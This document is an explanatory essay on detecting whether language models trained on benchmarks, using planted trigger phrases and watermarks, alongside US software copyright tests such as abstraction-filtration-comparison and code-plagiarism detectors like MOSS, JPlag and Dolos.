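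*Excess Separability* recommends applying the same principle to ordinary test questions. The makers set aside a random part of the benchmark before release and later compare a model's behaviour on the published and unpublished parts. Online discussion of the published questions could also make them more familiar to the model, but an evaluator would want to know about that kind of leak too.

Zhang and colleagues discuss proof that would convince a judge. An evaluator who is only deciding how far to trust a score can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

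### DyePack

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, use planted wrong answers as markers. They named the method after the dye that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money. It works like this for a multiple-choice benchmark:

1. Before release, the benchmark's makers choose several trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition-select one!"
2. For each phrase, they secretly draw one answer letter at random.
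3. They add each phrase to a group of questions, give the drawn letter as the correct answer whether or not it is, and mix these questions with the real ones.
4. When they evaluate a model, they record the letter it chooses most often for each phrase.
5. They count the phrases for which this letter matches the one they drew.

A model that never saw the benchmark may have odd habits, such as choosing A whenever it is unsure. With one phrase and ten options, it would match by luck 10% of the time. But its habits cannot depend on a secret draw, so with K options it has a 1/K chance of matching on each phrase, independently of the others. With B phrases, the chance of at least t matches is

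P(at least t matches) = Σ C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B − i), summed from i = t to B

where C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i phrases from B. For at least seven matches with eight phrases and ten options, this gives 8 × 0.1^7 × 0.9 + 0.1^8, or 0.000073%. That is about one false accusation per 1.4 million clean models.

The researchers tested this on five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They replaced a tenth of the items in a test set with trigger questions and trained each model on the set once. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, four of the trained models matched on all eight phrases and the fifth on seven. Before training, none had matched on more than one. The results on Big-Bench-Hard were just as clear.

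The method was less reliable on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions. The secret target there was one of ten ways to begin a reply, such as "I love questions like this!" Llama-2 matched the target on only four of eight phrases. Under the formula, a clean model would match that many about 0.5% of the time.

The guarantee covers false accusations but not missed leaks. These small models had just been trained on the test set and answered without step-by-step reasoning. A current model whose training data included the phrases once among trillions of words might not learn them, or might work out the right answer anyway. The method also makes the published answer key partly wrong, so only people who know which items are fake can score a model properly, and they have to keep that secret.

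### Watermarked questions

A watermark spreads the marker through the wording of the whole benchmark, so the answers can stay correct. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model rephrase each question. Before the model chose each token (a word or piece of a word), a secret key and the preceding tokens determined a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list. The software then made the model more likely to choose from that list. A model that trains on the rephrased questions picks up a slight preference for the same tokens. An evaluator can test a model by giving it the questions and counting how many of its next-token predictions are green, which should average about half if the model hasn't trained on them.

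Sander and colleagues trained billion-parameter models from scratch and included the watermarked benchmarks in the training data 4, 8 or 16 times. The table shows each model's accuracy gain in percentage points and the p-value, which is the chance that a clean model would make at least as many green predictions.

| Times in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3, p = 0.001 | +3.1, p = 0.06 | +5.1, p = 0.000002 |
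| 8 | +9.5, p = 0.000003 | +9.9, p = 0.00003 | +10.2, p < 10^-12 |
| 16 | +18.2, p < 10^-12 | +24.9, p < 10^-12 | +23.5, p < 10^-12 |

The test detected every gain above about 4 points, but the p-value does not measure how large the gain was. Gains of about 10 points had very different p-values, largely because the MMLU sample contains more text to test. Sander and colleagues also mistakenly call the p-value an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean, but that probability also depends on how common contamination is.

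The evaluator also needs the model's next-token predictions and its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Companies often keep these private. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, need only the text a model writes. They draw 250 secret word pairs at random and have a language model edit the questions so that the words in each pair appear together more often. Then they ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and check whether the secret pairs appear together more than other pairs do. A clean model's output cannot depend on which pairs were drawn, so the false positive rate has a strict limit, as in DyePack.

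Huang and colleagues detected the watermark in 58 of 60 fine-tuning runs at a 5% false positive rate, while the best earlier method that needs only text detected 36. The watermark was harder to detect when they mixed in other material. When the benchmark made up 3.3% of the fine-tuning text, the typical result was still significant for all four models, but at 0.7% it was significant for only the two larger ones. They did not test pre-training, where a benchmark would usually be a far smaller share of the text. Editing can also change a question's answer, and an automatic judge found that this had happened to about 4% of the edited MMLU questions.

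Even with a secret draw, a test can be unreliable if its statistics rest on other assumptions. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method in which a benchmark's makers publish one rephrased version, keep others private and compare how well a model predicts each. STAMP detected leaks that Sander and colleagues' method, using a moderate watermark, missed. But Huang and colleagues found that STAMP could flag clean models more often than its stated false positive rate.

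### Missing and deleted markers

Benchmark makers have to plant markers before release, so it is too late to add them to HumanEval or MMLU. SWE-bench's gold patches were public before the benchmark existed, so its makers could not have marked them. Code and mathematics also leave less room for rewording than ordinary prose does.

Anyone who wants to cheat can delete a canary, remove questions with odd phrases or rewrite the whole set. Sander and colleagues point out that a developer could also avoid their test by training a model to predict only the answers, so it never learns to produce the watermarked questions. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that no watermark can survive unlimited rewriting. Markers are therefore better at catching careless developers than dishonest ones, and finding no marker does not show that the training data was clean. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists canaries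 alongside other precautions, such as encrypting the test data and keeping some of it private.

Proof that a model trained on a benchmark does not show how much the training changed its score. When Cheng, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2 on part of MMLU-Pro for a single pass, its accuracy on those questions rose from 16.1% to 47.5%. They could measure the gain because they had tested the same model beforehand. Trigger phrases would have shown that Llama-2 had trained on the file, but not what its accuracy was before that training.

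## The abstraction-filtration-comparison test in software cases

Planted markers and shared errors help to prove copying in fact. The plaintiff in a software case must also prove that the defendant took enough of what copyright protects, and much of an ordinary program is not protected. Several US appeals courts identify the protected parts with the abstraction-filtration-comparison test, which Judge Walker set out in *Altai*. A court applying the test divides the plaintiff's program into levels of abstraction, removes the unprotected elements at each level, and compares what is left with the defendant's program.

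### ADAPTER and the two versions of OSCAR

ADAPTER was the component that let Computer Associates' scheduling program run on three IBM operating systems. The scheduler sent its operating system requests to ADAPTER, which translated them for whichever system the computer was running.

Altai had its own scheduler, ZEKE, which worked with only one of these systems, and customers wanted a version for another. Altai hired Claude Arney from Computer Associates to help. Arney persuaded Altai that ZEKE needed a component like ADAPTER, but did not mention where the idea came from. Altai named the component OSCAR. Version 3.4 contained the code Arney had copied. Eight other programmers rewrote it as version 3.5 in about six months, working from a description of the operating system services that ZEKE used.

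The trial judge found that OSCAR 3.4 infringed and awarded Computer Associates $364,444. Altai accepted this, since Arney had plainly copied the code. OSCAR 3.5 was harder to judge, because Computer Associates could claim only that Altai had copied the program's structure.

Walker agreed that copyright can protect a program's structure. US law treats programs as literary works, and a novelist can infringe copyright by taking another novel's plot without copying its words. But a program's structure is also functional, so he needed a way to decide how much of it copyright could protect.

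### The broader rule in *Whelan*

Judge Becker gave the best-known answer at the time in *Whelan Associates Inc. v. Jaslow Dental Laboratory, Inc., et al* (1986). Elaine Whelan had written Dentalab, which handled orders, invoices and other office work for dental laboratories. Rand Jaslow, whose family's laboratory had commissioned it, later developed a competing program, Dentcom, in a different programming language for smaller computers. Whelan's company did not allege that he had copied any code. Its expert testified that most of the two programs' file structures and screen outputs were virtually identical, and that five important subroutines performed almost identically.

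Becker held that the purpose of a useful work is its idea, and that everything not necessary to that purpose is expression. If there were several ways to achieve the purpose, the one the programmer chose was expression. Dentalab's purpose was to help run a dental laboratory. Other programs did that with different structures, so Becker concluded that Dentalab's structure was expression and that Jaslow had infringed.

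Walker thought this rule protected far too much, because it assumed that a program has only one idea. Each subroutine has its own purpose and so its own idea. Dentalab, for example, included payroll modules. A program can help run a dental laboratory without handling payroll, so on a literal reading of Becker's rule, even the idea of including payroll would count as expression.

### Abstraction

The first step comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1930 opinion about a play, *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*. Hand observed that a play can be described in increasingly general terms, until only a bare statement of its subject or its title is left. At some point, the description becomes too general for copyright to protect. Walker told courts to do the same with the allegedly copied program, starting with the code and retracing the designer's steps back to the program's purpose.

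In *The Gates Rubber Company v. Bando Chemical Industries, Limited*, Judge Ebel (1993) listed six levels of abstraction that fit many programs. The table lists them from most general to most specific, using an invented program for library fines as an example.

| Level | What it describes | In the library program |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | What the program is meant to do | Charge borrowers for overdue books |
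| Structure | How the modules fit together, including the order in which they run and the path the data takes | Read the loans, work out the fines, print the letters |
| Modules | The operations that each part performs and the types of data it handles | A part that takes a loan and returns a fine |
| Algorithms and data structures | The exact steps of an operation and the exact layout of the data | Multiply the days late by 25 cents and stop at $10; store each loan as a card number, a title and a due date |
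| Source code | The text in a programming language | `fine = min(days_late * 0.25, 10)` |
| Object code | The zeros and ones that the computer runs | The same line in binary |

According to Ebel, a program's main purpose is always an unprotected idea, and a module's basic function nearly always is too. Source code and object code are almost always protected unless one of the filters below applies. Whether the levels in between are protected depends on the program. Ebel did not expect his list to fit every program and thought judges would usually need experts to help apply it. The trial judge in *Altai* had used a different list: object code, source code, parameter lists, services required and general outline.

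### Filtration

At each level, the court then asks why each element is there. Walker filters out ideas, along with elements dictated by efficiency, required by outside factors, or taken from the public domain. Ebel also lists processes and facts.

**Efficiency.** When there is only one way to express an idea, or only a few, a copyright on the expression would give its owner a monopoly on the idea. Courts therefore treat the expression as merged with the idea and don't protect it, a rule called merger. The library program, for instance, has to calculate how many days late a book is. A Python programmer would normally write `(today - due_date).days`. A loop that counted forward from the due date one day at a time would give the same number, but hardly anyone would write it. The court asks whether the programmer needed this particular element to do the job efficiently, so it would filter out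 the short line even though the slow loop is possible. Under Becker's rule, the short line might have been protected, because the loop is another means to the same end.

**Outside factors.** Courts call these elements scènes à faire, a term from the theatre for scenes that a subject practically requires. In a dispute over works about the Hindenburg disaster, Walker's court had refused to count similarities such as German beer halls and German songs, because they are standard in stories about Nazi Germany. For software, he listed five outside factors:

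- the specifications of the computer
- compatibility with other programs
- computer manufacturers' design standards
- the demands of the industry that will use the program
- widely accepted programming practices

Suppose the library's catalogue exports its loans in a file where the due dates are in a column named `DUE_DT`. Any program that reads the file needs something like `row["DUE_DT"]`. A match on that name would be good evidence of copying if both programmers had been free to choose it, but they had to use the name in the file. Accepted practice is a looser constraint. Many Python files contain the line `if __name__ == "__main__":`, which marks code to run only when someone starts that file directly. A programmer could often leave it out, but its presence in two files shows only that both follow a convention. Walker cited a similar case, in which a court refused to protect four modules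 of a teleprompter program because any such program would contain them.

**The public domain.** Anyone may use public domain material, and a programmer who includes it in a copyrighted program does not come to own it. If the library program checks card numbers with `valid_card(number)`, a function whose author gave up all rights to it, the court removes that function. Walker applied this rule to code that had entered the public domain through free program exchanges. Publishing code online does not by itself put it in the public domain. Open-source authors, for example, usually keep their copyright and allow reuse on conditions.

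**Processes and facts.** A process is a method of getting a result, such as charging 25 cents a day up to a limit of $10. Copyright does not protect the method, though it may protect the way a programmer wrote it down. The facts in Ebel's case were constants in Design Flex, a program that helped Gates Rubber's salespeople choose the right belt for an industrial machine. The program combined published formulas with constants that Gates had worked out from many tests. Gates said its engineers had spent thousands of hours on the constants and had used judgement in choosing them. Ebel still treated them as facts about belts, which Gates had discovered and not created. After *Feist*, the work that went into them did not make them protectable.

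### Comparison

The court now compares what is left of the plaintiff's program with the defendant's program. It asks whether the defendant copied any of the remaining material and how important the copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole. No formula or percentage settles the case. Ebel described the judgement as mainly qualitative and made case by case, so a short passage can be enough if it matters a great deal to the program.

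Suppose the library program's author sorted late borrowers into groups called "forgetful", "dawdling" and "hopeless", and wrote a different letter for each. Sending sterner letters to people who are later is an idea, so the court filters it out. But neither the task nor the catalogue required those three groups, those names or that wording. If a rival program had the same groups and letters, the court would have to decide how important they were to the original program.

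For software, Walker dropped the limits that *Arnstein* had put on expert testimony, because judges and jurors may not understand code without help. The trial judge in *Altai* had appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, as the court's own expert. Computer Associates complained that the judge relied too heavily on Davis, but Walker concluded that the judge had made the decision himself.

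The comparison at each level came out as follows:

| Level | ADAPTER and OSCAR 3.5 | Why it did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Virtually no identical lines | There was no similarity |
| Parameter lists (the information that passes in and out of a subroutine) and macros (single instructions that start a series of operations) | Some resembled each other | Most were in the public domain or functionally necessary, and the few protected ones contributed little to the program |
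| Services requested from the operating system | The lists overlapped | The operating system and the scheduling program determined them |
| Organisational charts | They were similar | They were simple and obvious to anyone who knew how the programs worked |

OSCAR 3.5 therefore did not infringe. The trial judge had reached this result by filtering OSCAR 3.5, but Walker told courts to filter the plaintiff's program instead in future cases. The defendant's program may contain a lot of material unrelated to the dispute, and a court that starts by filtering it may also overlook the copying of a small but vital part of the plaintiff's program.

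The ruling does not mean that the eight programmers created OSCAR 3.5 independently. The court had assumed access, and the rewrite was meant to keep as much of OSCAR 3.4 as Altai legitimately could. Some of the shared structure may well have come from ADAPTER, but copyright did not protect that structure. Walker sent a separate trade secret claim back to the trial court, because trade secret law can protect ideas that copyright does not.

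### Filtered elements as evidence of copying

Walker disregarded efficient elements because nobody should own them and because they are poor evidence of copying. For some other elements that the filter removes, only the first reason applies.

Gates's constants are the clearest example. Steven Piderit had access to Design Flex as a Gates employee, and there was evidence that he took a copy with him when he joined Bando, a competitor. There he wrote a similar program called Chauffeur, which used Gates's trade-secret constants. Ebel held that the constants could not count towards infringement because they were facts, but called their use "strong evidence on the factual issue of copying". A rival might have recovered a few of them by trial and error, but would be unlikely to end up with the same set by chance.

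Ebel therefore suggested that courts should often compare the whole programs first, to decide whether the defendant copied anything, and filter afterwards, to decide whether the copying was unlawful. A court that filters first may discard useful evidence, because if two programs share a protected element and the defendant is known to have copied unprotected ones, the protected element is more likely to have been copied too. An evaluator only needs to know where a benchmark answer came from, so the reason an element is standard matters more than whether anyone can own it.

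The two belt programs also shared errors. Both jumped to the wrong menu if the cursor was over a certain character, and both detected when a maximum distance was smaller than the minimum but tried to calculate it anyway. Gates argued that copyright should protect the errors because courts had called common errors the strongest evidence of copying. Ebel replied that an element can be excellent evidence of copying without being protected. He also noted testimony that the errors had different causes in the two programs. If so, they were weak evidence even of copying, and finding this out required reading the code.

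The trial judge had given the constants special weight in finding infringement, and had treated several other elements as protected without properly filtering them. The appeals court set the finding aside and sent the copyright claim back to the trial court.

### Who has to show what belongs in the filter

Neither opinion settled which side has to do the filtering. The Federal Circuit decided *SAS Institute, Inc. v. World Programming Limited* (2023) on that question. SAS sells software for statistical analysis, and its customers write their own programs in the SAS Language. World Programming built a competing system that runs the same programs. SAS claimed copyright in its "input formats", the vocabulary and syntax that users write, and its "output designs", the form in which the results appear. It did not claim that World Programming had copied its code.

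The trial judge used a sequence that the Eleventh Circuit had developed in an earlier case, and the Federal Circuit approved it:

1. The plaintiff shows that it has a valid copyright and that the defendant copied from the work.
2. The defendant says which kind of unprotected material the copied elements are, with evidence where appropriate.
3. The plaintiff then has to identify exactly which of the copied elements are protected, and prove it.

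Under the second step, the plaintiff does not have to prove that none of the many exceptions applies to anything in its program. World Programming showed that a 1976 version of SAS was in the public domain and that many of the current formats were identical or nearly identical to those in that version. It also showed that anyone was free to use the SAS Language. Its expert identified other unprotected elements, including statistical methods and conventional tables and graphs.

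SAS answered that its work was creative. Its expert filtered out nothing, so the judge excluded his report and dismissed the case. The Federal Circuit upheld both decisions by two votes to one. The majority said that a plaintiff cannot establish protection just by calling an element creative or pointing out that other choices exist. Becker had treated the existence of other choices as nearly enough to establish protection. The majority also approved of holding a hearing before trial in which the judge decides which elements are protected, so that a jury would compare only those.

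### Substantial similarity in recent AI cases

US judges still require substantial similarity in claims over AI outputs, according to Whitford's *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (2026). In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let authors proceed with claims over ChatGPT's summaries of their books. He found that one summary conveyed a work's "overall tone and feel" through its plot, characters and themes, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025). The law firm Miller Johnson (2025) describes a similar ruling against the AI company Cohere over summaries of news articles, some of which allegedly copied whole paragraphs. But an artist who accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to adapt his work for book covers failed to show substantial similarity, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP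 Claims Tossed, For Now*.

The rulings on ChatGPT and Cohere decided only that the claims were plausible enough to continue. They also concern prose, and Ebel found a "total concept and feel" test unhelpful for comparing code. Stein has yet to decide whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, which *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) calls the key issue in the case.

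The judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* used a method closer to filtration, though the dispute concerned training data, not outputs. Ross had trained a legal search tool on questions that allegedly copied Thomson Reuters' headnotes, short summaries of points in court opinions. A question could resemble a headnote simply because both followed the wording of the opinion, so the judge compared 2,830 questions with both the headnotes and the opinions. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* reports that he found strong circumstantial evidence of copying for 2,243 headnotes, whose wording closely matched the questions but not the opinions.

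### Criticisms and replies

Computer Associates and some of its supporters argued that the three-step test protects too little, because programmers put most of their effort into design and may invest less in it if competitors can take the result. Becker had made a similar argument for his broader rule, citing an estimate that only 20% of the cost of developing a program goes into coding. Walker replied that copyright does not exist to reward hard work, as *Feist* had confirmed, and that the broader rule let the first company in a field lock up basic techniques. He expected his test to narrow protection. He also doubted that copyright was ideally suited to software and mentioned patents as a possible alternative.

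A more technical objection is that the result can depend on how the judge describes the program. In the library example, "send sterner letters to people who are later" is an unprotected idea, but "sort borrowers into three named groups and write to each" might be protected structure. Both describe the same part of the program. In the *Gates Rubber* trial, the judge similarly protected a module that contained algorithms, rejecting the argument that algorithms are unprotected processes. He also protected the program's "fundamental tasks" without explaining what they were. Ebel would normally have taken that phrase to mean the program's purposes, which are never protected.

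Ebel answered that the levels are only a tool for finding what to filter, and he sent the disputed elements back for clearer definitions and analysis. Walker quoted Hand's remark that nobody had ever fixed the boundary between idea and expression and nobody ever could. Walker hoped later cases would make the limits clearer, and he allowed courts to modify the test for technology it did not fit. Both judges thus conceded most of the objection. A list of levels makes a judge's choices easier for another court to check, but two careful judges could still choose differently.

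Judge Newman, who dissented in *SAS*, objected that a court can filter out every piece of a program and miss the originality in how the pieces fit together. A novel is protected even though no author owns its individual words. *Feist* had likewise allowed protection for an original arrangement of facts. Newman thought the majority had used an infringement test to decide whether SAS had anything to protect. She also noted SAS's argument that World Programming had copied decades of later additions, not the 1976 version. World Programming's own expert had conceded that all the input formats he examined had changed since then.

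The majority agreed that an arrangement of unprotected elements can sometimes be protected, but said that SAS had the same burden of proof for an arrangement as for a single element and had offered no evidence to meet it. That explains why SAS lost, but it does not answer the general objection. A better answer is that the abstraction step includes structure as one of its levels, so a court that applies the test properly must consider the arrangement as an element in its own right. The court could still overlook the arrangement if the defendant lists many standard parts and nobody describes how they fit together. Courts have also considered arrangement in AI cases. Naraghi's *Courts Decline to Short Circuit AI Copyright Claims* reports a ruling that an AI-generated summary may infringe if it captures a work's selection and arrangement of characters, narrative structure and plot elements.

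## How code-plagiarism detectors find matches and discard standard code

Walker's test requires a judge, and usually experts, to go through a program element by element. A lecturer who sets one exercise for 50 students can't do that, because 50 programs make 1,225 pairs. Many lecturers therefore use software that ranks the pairs by similarity, and read only the most suspicious ones. The designers of these detectors added filters to discard code that every student would write. These filters are much cruder than the legal ones, but a computer can apply them to thousands of programs.

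### Tokens and syntax trees

Most detectors start by converting each program into a simpler form. Some break it into tokens, which here are units of program structure, such as an assignment or the start of a loop. Others build a syntax tree, which records how the program's parts nest inside one another. These detectors drop comments and layout, ignore the names the programmer chose, and then look for sequences that two programs share.

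JPlag, a detector from the University of Karlsruhe, uses tokens. Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen (2002), in *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag*, show how it converts a short Java program that counts characters. These are the main lines:

| Java code | Tokens |
|---|---|
| `int count = 0;` | variable definition, assignment |
| `while (System.in.read() != -1)` | method call, start of loop |
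| `count++;` | assignment, end of loop |
| `System.out.println(count+" chars.");` | method call |

Renaming a variable such as `count` would not change JPlag's tokens. JPlag's default settings also ignore the operators and values inside an expression, so `price = net + tax` and `area = width * height` each become one assignment token.

Tokenising is a simple kind of abstraction, and JPlag's tokens fall somewhere between source code and algorithms on Ebel's list of levels. JPlag compares programs only at that level, whereas a court considers every level. JPlag would probably have found little in Altai's rewritten OSCAR, because Computer Associates was complaining about the program's overall structure.

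### The four clone types

Researchers call similar pieces of code "clones" and sort them into four types. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) also uses these types. *Clone Detection* (Koschke, 2007) defines type 1 as code that is identical except for layout and comments. Types 2 and 3 allow progressively more differences, and type 4 covers code that does the same thing in another way. The examples below are clones of the line `fine = min(days_late * 0.25, 10)` from the library program.

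| Type | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layout and comments | `fine = min(days_late*0.25, 10)  # in dollars` |
| 2 | Also names, constants and data types | `charge = min(n * 0.25, 10)` |
| 3 | Also some statements, which may be new, missing or changed | `charge = min(n * 0.25, 10)`, then `print(charge)` |
| 4 | Everything except the behaviour | `charge = 10 if n > 40 else n / 4` |

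Token-based detectors find type 1 and type 2 clones easily, because the tokens are the same. Type 3 clones have shorter matching runs, and type 4 clones may have none.

Missing type 4 clones does little harm when the question is whether a model copied a benchmark answer. Every answer that passes the hidden tests behaves like the gold solution, at least on the tested inputs, so all passing answers are roughly type 4 clones of it. Matching behavior is therefore not evidence of copying.

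### Winnowing

The best-known detector, MOSS (Measure of Software Similarity), dates from 1994. Alex Aiken runs it as a free internet service. MOSS compares programs by their k-grams, which are runs of k consecutive characters. A file has almost as many k-grams as characters, so storing them all for a large collection would take too much space. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the winnowing algorithm, which keeps a small sample of each file's k-grams. It chooses them so that two files with a long enough passage in common always share at least one sampled k-gram.

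The algorithm has six steps:

1. Remove features that don't matter, such as spaces and capital letters.
2. List every k-gram in the file.
3. Turn each k-gram into a number, called a hash, with a fixed formula. The same k-gram always gets the same hash.
4. Slide a window along the list so that it covers w hashes at a time.
5. Select the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. The selected hashes are the file's fingerprints.
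6. Look for fingerprints that also occur in other files.

Schleimer and his co-authors demonstrate this on the lyric "A do run run run, a do run run". Without spaces, punctuation and capitals, it becomes `adorunrunrunadorunrun`. With k = 5, the k-grams are `adoru`, `dorun`, `orunr` and so on, 17 in all. Suppose that the first 12 have these hashes:

77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98, 8, 88, 67, 39

The last five k-grams are the same as the first five, so they have the same hashes, from 77 to 98.

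With w = 4, the first window contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the algorithm selects 17. The second window drops 77 and adds 98, but 17 is still the smallest and the algorithm doesn't need to store it again. The fourth window contains 17, 98, 50 and 17, so the algorithm takes the 17 on the right. The 14 windows give five fingerprints:

| Windows | Hashes they cover | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50 | 17, in 4th place |
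| 4 and 5 | 17, 98, 50, 17, 98 | 17, in 7th place |
| 6 to 9 | 50, 17, 98, 8, 88, 67, 39 | 8, in 9th place |
| 10 to 12 | 88, 67, 39, 77, 74, 42 | 39, in 12th place |
| 13 and 14 | 77, 74, 42, 17, 98 | 17, in 16th place |

Now suppose that another file contains the eight characters `adorunru`. They include four 5-grams, with the hashes 77, 74, 42 and 17. These fill one window, and the algorithm selects 17 from it, just as it did in the first file. The choice depends only on what is in the window, so the rest of the file makes no difference. Winnowing is therefore certain to detect any shared passage of at least

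w + k − 1

characters, which is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 here. It never detects a passage shorter than k, and it may or may not detect one in between.

Simpler ways of sampling have no such guarantee. If the algorithm kept every fourth hash, one extra character at the start of a file would shift all the positions, and the copy might share no fingerprints with the original. Another method keeps only hashes divisible by a fixed number. In the example, only 8 and 88 are divisible by 4, so a file that copied just `adorunrun` would go undetected. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this method on 500,000 web pages, keeping hashes divisible by 50, one stretch of almost 30,000 characters had no fingerprint.

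On random text, winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, or 2% when w is 100. The researchers proved that any method that selects hashes using only the contents of each window must keep at least 1.5/(w + 1), so winnowing is close to the best possible.

### JPlag's tiles and Dolos's trees

JPlag compares complete token sequences instead of samples, using a method called greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs and marks it as a tile, so that those tokens can't match anything else. It then looks for the next longest run, and stops when no unmarked match of at least nine tokens remains. Always taking the longest match doesn't guarantee the greatest total coverage, but a search for the best combination would take too long. The similarity of programs A and B is

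sim(A, B) = 2 × tokens covered by tiles / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

If A has 120 tokens, B has 80, and they share tiles of 30 and 20 tokens, the similarity is 2 × 50 / 200, or 50%. The order of the tiles doesn't matter.

Dolos, a newer detector from Ghent University, combines syntax trees with winnowing. As Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024) explain in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, Dolos builds a tree for each program and masks the names, comments and contents of text strings. It then converts the tree to a sequence of tokens and selects fingerprints from the k-grams of that sequence. Parsers are available for more than 130 programming languages, and the rest of the software doesn't depend on the language. Researchers have also used Dolos to search training data and to check code written by language models.

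Dolos suggests a similarity threshold for each set of programs. It measures how similar each program is to its closest match in the set and plots the distribution of these similarities. If some students copied, the plot should have two humps, one for independent work and one at higher similarity for copies, and Dolos puts the threshold where they meet. This method assumes that everyone was solving the same exercise. It also needs two humps, and a class in which nobody copied would have only one.

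### Jaccard similarity and containment

A detector that has found the shared k-grams still has to turn them into a score. Two common scores are Jaccard similarity, which Xu and colleagues used in LiCoEval, and containment. If A and B are the sets of distinct k-grams in two files, then

Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Here |A ∩ B| is the number of k-grams in both files, and |A ∪ B| is the number in either. Containment is the share of A's k-grams that also occur in B. The two scores are close when the files are about the same length, but they diverge when someone copies a short file from a long one:

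| File A | File B | In both | Jaccard | Containment of A in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 k-grams | 40 k-grams | 38 | 38/42 = 90% | 38/40 = 95% |
| 40 k-grams | 1,000 k-grams | 38 | 38/1,002 = 4% | 38/40 = 95% |

In the second row, someone took nearly all of A from B, but the Jaccard similarity is only 4%. JPlag's formula would also give a low score, about 7% if the figures were token counts.

Gold solutions are usually short and the files in training data can be long, so Jaccard similarity could easily miss a leak. LiCoEval's unseen group may also contain some seen code for the same reason. The researchers removed functions whose Jaccard similarity to a training function reached 0.2, but a function contained in full within another more than five times as long scores below 0.2.

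Containment has the opposite weakness. If A is very short, a long file may contain all of its k-grams by chance, so a high score means little.

### Filters for standard code

Lecturers often give students starter code, which every submission will then contain. MOSS lets lecturers supply this code as a base file, takes fingerprints of it, and discards any match that involves them. Prechelt and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison of MOSS and JPlag for using programs with shared starter code, which the two tools handled very differently.

 

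A second filter discards code that many students write without a template. According to the University of Waterloo's *Basics of Running Moss*, MOSS ignores any passage that appears more times than the limit set by the `-m` option, because a passage that appears in many programs is probably legitimate. The guide suggests trying a limit of 3 or 4 for exercises with short solutions.

The minimum match length is a filter too. MOSS ignores anything shorter than k, and JPlag ignores anything shorter than nine tokens, because short matches are often just common idioms. Each of these settings has a rough legal counterpart, except the masking of names and comments:

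| Setting | Closest legal filter | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Base file | Public domain material | The lecturer supplies the list in advance, while a court decides from evidence |
| Limit on appearances | Widely accepted programming practices | MOSS counts the programs but can't tell why they share the passage |
| Minimum match length | Merger | Short code often has few alternatives, but a short passage can also be distinctive |
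| Masked names and comments | None | A court could keep names and comments that the programmer chose freely |

For SWE-bench, the natural base file is the project's code before the fix. The matches would then exclude the Astropy lines that Claude Opus 4.5 quoted in OpenAI's audit.

The limit on appearances is riskier because, if it were set to 3, MOSS would ignore a passage that four students had copied from one another. Dolos instead clusters such programs for the lecturer to examine, because a large group of students with the same code may have shared a solution on social media. The same ambiguity would affect a search of training data, where hundreds of projects may have copied a gold patch.

 

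Masking names and comments helps catch students, who may change them to hide copying. But programmers have the most freedom in writing names and comments, so these can be the best evidence of copying. Zeidman (2004), in *Detecting Source-Code Plagiarism*, criticises JPlag and similar tools for discarding them. He cites a dispute between two chip-design software companies, Cadence and Avant!, in which comments in Avant!'s programs had the same misspellings as comments in Cadence's. A model that answers a benchmark question usually has no reason to disguise its source, so an evaluator should keep the names and comments. LiCoEval, for example, required at least one identical comment.

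### CodeMatch and the innocent causes of similarity

Robert Zeidman, an expert witness in software disputes, developed CodeMatch because he found existing detectors too inaccurate for cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Iterative Filtering of Retrieved Information to Increase Relevance*, Zeidman explains that it scores four kinds of similarity separately and combines them:

ρ = k_s ρ_s + k_c ρ_c + k_i ρ_i + k_q ρ_q

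Here ρ_s is the score for statements, ρ_c for comments, ρ_i for identifiers (the names in the code) and ρ_q for the longest matching sequence of instructions. Each k is a weight. Separate scores let an expert see, for example, that two files have the same comments but different statements.

Zeidman also objected that MOSS's sampling could miss copied programs. Winnowing's guarantee largely removes this risk for long passages, but not for short ones or for comments that the software has already discarded.

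CodeMatch filters after the comparison. The user lists statements, comments, names, files or folders to ignore, and the program recalculates the scores. A large comparison could take a week, so running it again with new settings was impractical. The first results also helped users decide what to list. For example, two Windows programs may make the same requests to the operating system. Names such as "index", "count" and "result" also turned up in many files, according to an article in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. Filtering cut review time from days to hours or even minutes. This order also fits Ebel's advice to compare whole programs before filtering, because the expert sees all the similarities before removing any.

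Zeidman (2018), in *Detecting Software IP Theft*, lists five innocent causes of similarity and ways to check for them:

| Cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| Both programs include third-party code | Search the web and look for identifying comments |
| The same tool generated code for both | Look for identifying comments and names, and search the web |
| Both use common names | Search the web and draw on experience |
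| Both use common algorithms | Draw on experience |
| The same person wrote both | Look for repeated misspellings and unusual phrases or names |

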